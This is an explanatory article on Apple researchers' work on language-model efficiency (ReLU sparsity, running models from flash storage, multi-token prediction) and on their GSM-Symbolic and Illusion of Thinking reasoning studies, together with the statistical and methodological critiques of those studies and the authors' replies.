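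The gains over ordinary distillation are all below one percentage point. Each reported accuracy is the best test result from 120 trials with different settings, which tends to overstate performance on new data. The researchers also claim that an assistant of any size helps, but in their CIFAR-100 results, an eight-layer assistant gave 44.28%, compared with 44.57% without one. As a rule of thumb, they suggest choosing an assistant whose accuracy, rather than size, is about halfway between the teacher's and the student's.

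### Skipping calculations that come out as zero

At Apple, Farajtabar's group looked for ways to make existing language models run with less computation. One method depends on the activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to its internal values between layers. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) turns every negative value into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Many newer models use smoother functions such as SiLU, which turns −3 into about −0.14 rather than 0.

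The difference matters because the next layer multiplies each value by a row of parameters, and the computer can skip the whole row if the value is zero. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) first trained models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch with different activation functions and found that they performed similarly.

They then replaced the functions in two finished models, Llama 7B and Falcon 7B, and trained them further to recover accuracy. In a second version, they also added ReLUs at other points. For Llama 7B, the calculations per token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 6.6 billion to 4.8 billion in the first version and 2.9 billion in the second. Its average accuracy on nine tests fell from 68.4% to 67.1% in the first version and 66.4% in the second. For Falcon 7B, calculations per token fell from 6.6 billion to 2.2 billion, and average accuracy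 fell from 66.8% to 64.8%.

Some individual scores fell by more than the average. Falcon's score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell from 74.5% to 67.6%. The extra training used 30 to 50 billion tokens, about 3–5% of Llama's original training, and Mirzadeh and colleagues expect further training to narrow the gap.

The results suggest that modifying a larger model is a better way to save computation than using a smaller one. A modified model of 2.7 billion parameters needed 1.1 billion calculations per token and scored 53.1%, while an unmodified model of 1.3 billion parameters from the same family needed 1.3 billion and scored 50.7%. These savings were counted in calculations rather than measured in time, and they make a model faster only on hardware and software that can skip the zeros.

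### Running a model from flash storage

Personal devices also have limited memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, which is more working memory than most phones have. Flash storage, where a device keeps its files, has much more space but is far slower. In *LLM in a flash* (2023), Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the full model in flash storage and read parameters into working memory only when needed.

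They combined several techniques. About a third of the model always stays in memory. For the rest, a small extra network predicts which internal units will be active (non-zero), so the device can leave the others in storage. The device also keeps in memory the units that were active for the last few tokens, because many will be active again. The researchers stored each unit's incoming and outgoing parameters side by side, since flash storage is faster at reading large blocks.

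The table shows what each technique added for OPT 6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, on an Apple M1 Max computer.

| Technique added | Data read per token | Reading speed | Reading time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: read the whole model each time | 13.4 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 2,196 ms |
| Keep half the model in memory | 6.7 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 1,090 ms |
| Predict which units will be active | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 738 ms |
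| Keep recently active units | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 164 ms |
| Store related parameters together | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 87 ms |

With calculation and memory management included, the time per token fell from 3,182 to 669 milliseconds on the M1 Max's main processor, and from 2,218 to 84 on a machine with an NVIDIA graphics card. The reduced times work out to about 1.5 tokens a second on the M1 Max and 12 on the NVIDIA machine, so speed still depends heavily on the hardware.

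These speedups, of nearly 5 and 26 times, are relative to reading the whole model for every token. Keeping half the model in memory is a fairer baseline, because the new method uses about that much memory too. On the main processor, Falcon 7B took 1,947 milliseconds with that baseline and 706 with the full method, which was 2.8 times faster. For Llama 2 7B, the full method was 1.9 times faster.

The method also needs a model with many zeros, so Alizadeh and colleagues used the ReLU version of Falcon from the group's earlier work. They tested one conversation at a time, with enough memory for about half the model. They didn't study energy use systematically, but they found that because generation took longer, their approach used more energy in total than a dense model (one without many zeros) of similar size, which is a serious drawback for a phone.

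More recent work does the calculations inside the flash memory itself. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) estimates that this could make generation 3.1 times faster for short texts, using 2.7 times less energy, and 4.4 times faster for long texts, using 6.8 times less energy. These figures come from a model of the hardware, not from a working phone.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Language models normally produce one token per pass through the model. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict several tokens in one pass. Farajtabar is the paper's last author.

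The researchers add up to eight placeholders to the end of the text, and the model fills them with guesses about what comes next. In the next step, the model checks the guesses against what it would have produced one token at a time. It keeps them up to the first mistake, so the quality of the text doesn't drop.

With eight placeholders, an 8-billion-parameter model produced an average of 3.17 tokens per step. The average was above 5 for computer code and school mathematics, where the next words are often predictable, but only 1.91 for questions about obscure facts. Samragh and colleagues call this a speedup, but they counted tokens per step and didn't measure time. Each step also takes more calculation than usual, because the model also processes the guesses and placeholders.

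Forgetting was also a problem here. When the researchers added new parameters in the usual way and trained them for the new skill, the model's accuracy on a science test fell sharply. They solved this by using the new parameters only for the placeholders. The model processes ordinary tokens exactly as before, so it can't lose its earlier abilities. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) avoids the risk by getting predictions of several tokens from an unchanged model, without any extra training.

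## Apple: tests of reasoning in language models

For their papers on reasoning, Farajtabar and his colleagues at Apple tested language models that other companies had already trained. They could change the questions but not the training, and they usually didn't know what the training data contained. It is easy to measure how often such a model is wrong but much harder to find out why, and most of the dispute about the two papers is over why the models gave wrong answers.

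### GSM-Symbolic: familiar questions with new details

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of more than 8,000 school maths questions that need only the four basic operations. The questions are public and may be in models' training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues tested this by turning 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions that need the same steps as the originals.

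The researchers tested 25 models. Four were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview, and the other 21 were open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Llama families. Each prompt included eight worked examples.

Scores varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 apart. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Models also tended to do unusually well on the original wording, often by more than one standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues counted 21 such models out of 25, although a count from their results table gives 20. They suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data.

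They also made the questions longer. One template is about a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of 6 + 25 = $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the total becomes 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. Another clause takes 25% off bills above $10, which reduces the total to $18.

In another test, they added a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

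The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8B, instruction-trained | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-trained | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
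| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The paper's often-quoted drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points and refers to Phi-3-mini. The strongest models lost little or no accuracy when the numbers in the problems changed, and o1-preview still did well with two extra clauses, but irrelevant remarks lowered every model's accuracy. Showing Llama3-8B and Phi-3 eight examples whose solutions correctly ignored such remarks didn't help.

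To explain these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that current language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. They use "logical reasoning" to mean using logical steps to reach a new goal, rather than recalling or imitating a solution. A model that only imitates would do worse on altered questions, but so would one that reasons correctly and sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes or misjudges what the questioner wants.

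### The statistical objection

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that chance alone could produce the spread in scores between sets. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1%, and its actual standard deviation was only 3.0.

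Chance also affects the score on the original wording, which comes from just 100 questions. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this, only four of the 25 models showed a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model did worse on the new versions, and Llama3-8B did better. Comparing seven largely unrelated models as a group gave weak evidence of a general decline.

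Two of those four differences may come from mistakes in the data. In the results table of *GSM-Symbolic*, Gemma-7B and its instruction-trained version have the same average (25.6) and standard deviation (3.25) on the new questions, although they scored 50 and 33 on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8B also share an average and a standard deviation. Different models would hardly ever match so closely, so some entries are probably copies. If so, Gemma-7B's steep decline and Llama3-8B's improvement may not be real.

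In a revised version, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who has understood a school maths question should get it right every time, so it makes no sense to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. They point to the versions with new names but the same numbers, some of which Gemma2-9B got wrong after answering the original correctly. Harder arithmetic can't explain those errors. This is good evidence that the model is unreliable, but a careless reasoner would make the same kind of mistake.

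Arithmetic does matter for the versions with new numbers. The paper's example is a question about 62 toys, but its template uses totals between 100 and 500. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found a shift towards larger numbers across the whole set. They reran 20 of the open models, using a method that allows some questions to be harder than others, and found significant changes in eight, not including Gemma-7B. Four of these changes were no longer significant once they took the size of the numbers into account.

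The models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write code and use a computer for the arithmetic. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than reliance on learned patterns. The hypothesis may therefore hold for only some models.

Arithmetic errors explain much less of the drop in accuracy caused by added clauses. On questions with two extra clauses, Gemma2-9B got 97.1% of its individual calculations right. Even with ten calculations per question, about 75% of its answers would be correct if it made only arithmetic errors, but it scored 41.8%.

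### Irrelevant or ambiguous remarks

Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that irrelevant remarks significantly lowered the accuracy of all 25 models. The meaning of this result depends on whether the remarks were clearly irrelevant, and the published examples vary. In one clear case, the question asks what Liam must pay now for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

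Another question is how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $63 − $24 = $39, and many people might read the question that way too.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple hadn't released its questions with irrelevant remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 questions. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged the remarks truly irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. On those, accuracy fell by at most two points, a difference that could be due to chance.

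Since GPT-4o was also in the original study, progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation. Ambiguous wording probably caused part of the original drop. However, the filter may have removed tricky but fair remarks along with the ambiguous ones, and the original questions are still needed to settle this. A second model judging the remarks kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the drop was not significant with that selection either.

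### The Illusion of Thinking: puzzles of adjustable size

For reasoning models, Shojaee and colleagues wanted questions whose difficulty they could control. They also distrusted competition maths, because people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American contest, than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. Models may have seen the older questions in training. The researchers chose four puzzles instead:

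- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of *n* disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
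- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model distilled from R1. They took 25 samples per model for each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

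On easy puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. As puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more before answering. Close to the point of collapse they began to write less, although most were well below their token limit. This decline in writing was clearest in o3-mini.

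The researchers also looked at the solutions Claude tried before answering. On easy puzzles it often found the right one early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles it found the right solution late, and on hard ones it never found it.

Shojaee and colleagues gave models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the others on top of it. In perhaps their most surprising result, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They found the same for Checker Jumping, but the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle was a search that tries possible moves and backs up after dead ends. It doesn't specify which move to make next, so this test provides little evidence about whether models can follow a given procedure.

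The number of moves was also a poor guide to how difficult a puzzle was for models. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, making its first mistake as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training.

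### Objections and replies

Alex Lawsen raised the most widely shared objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment dated 10 June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues replied to these and other criticisms in a November 2025 revision.

**Output limits.** Lawsen estimated that each move takes ten tokens. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, but thirteen need 8,191, or about 82,000, which exceeds the output limit. The revision leaves out puzzles with more than twelve disks. But the models failed much earlier. Eight disks need only 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. In the second version of the comment, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well below the limit and argues that models cut long answers short. Some models do this, but it doesn't explain illegal moves near the start.

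Lawsen also pointed out that long answers leave more room for mistakes. A model with a 99% chance of getting each move right would solve about 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and 8% with eight. So accuracy can fall steeply even if the model hasn't reached a limit on its reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely next token, and its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but the most likely token can also be wrong, and those errors add up. River Crossing is better evidence for their position, because 11 moves give small errors little chance to accumulate.

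**Unsolvable puzzles.** River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Lawsen noticed that the original study had included such cases and counted them as failures. The revision stops at five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues explain that larger puzzles work best with a four-person boat, which changes the puzzles' structure, but they don't state plainly that the original study's larger puzzles were impossible. Removing those puzzles barely changes the finding, since most models already failed at three pairs.

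The revision also changes the Blocks World prompt, although this change isn't among the listed replies. Lawsen had objected that the prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be much harder to find than just any valid one, even though the simulator accepted any valid solution. The revised prompt asks only for a sequence of moves.

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a program that prints the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution, instead of listing the moves themselves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data. They compared using tools to a student asking to use software for the integrals in an exam meant to test whether the student understands them.

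Neither test isolates reasoning. Writing a well-known program may test recall, while listing 255 moves mostly tests careful execution. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article that otherwise supports the paper, concedes that many people also fail at eight disks. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, objects that chatbots come with tools such as a code interpreter, so there is little reason to judge the language model alone. That is a good argument about what AI products can do, but Shojaee and colleagues were asking about the model itself.

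Lawsen's comment was partly a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's later explanation that the comment was meant as "obvious satire" and that readers took it for serious research. Lawsen had the idea, ran the experiments and spotted the River Crossing mistake, but credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The first version contained errors. One was the assumption that models had to write out the full list of moves at every step, which Lawsen attributes to a human reader of the draft, not to Claude. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the comment an "error-ridden joke". But Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Apple's researchers changed their paper accordingly.

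### Farajtabar's public statements

Farajtabar presented *GSM-Symbolic* in a thread of 13 posts on 10 October 2024. He opened by asking whether language models can truly reason or are "just sophisticated pattern matchers" (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2024). Marcus quotes his answer in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*: "we found no evidence of formal reasoning in language models". Farajtabar added that pattern matching better explains their behaviour, and that changing names can alter results by about 10%.

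The paper presents pattern matching more cautiously, as a hypothesis. The title of Marcus's article also leaves out the difference between finding no evidence of formal reasoning and showing that there is none.

The revised puzzle paper is more qualified in some respects. It describes the puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", but still suggests that current approaches may be facing fundamental barriers. His more recent work, such as *Compute When Worth It*, aims to improve reasoning models.

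### Comparison with the models of 2026

The two papers tested models from 2025 or earlier. By late 2026, AI models had proved major open conjectures in mathematics, and computers had checked the proofs. A formal proof fails if even one step is wrong, so it is no longer reasonable to claim that language models in general can't produce formal reasoning.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had also suggested that more training data would not improve reasoning. They based this on Phi-3.5, which was trained further on 10,000 questions with one added clause and got slightly better at those but worse at questions with two added clauses. One small model and one kind of training are too little evidence for a general prediction.

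The measurements of older models still stand, and the new proofs test a different ability. A proof checker can catch a wrong step, and the model can then try again. In Apple's puzzles, a single illegal move counted as failure and the models had no tools. A model could therefore help prove a conjecture and still make mistakes when it has to write out hundreds of moves without checking them.
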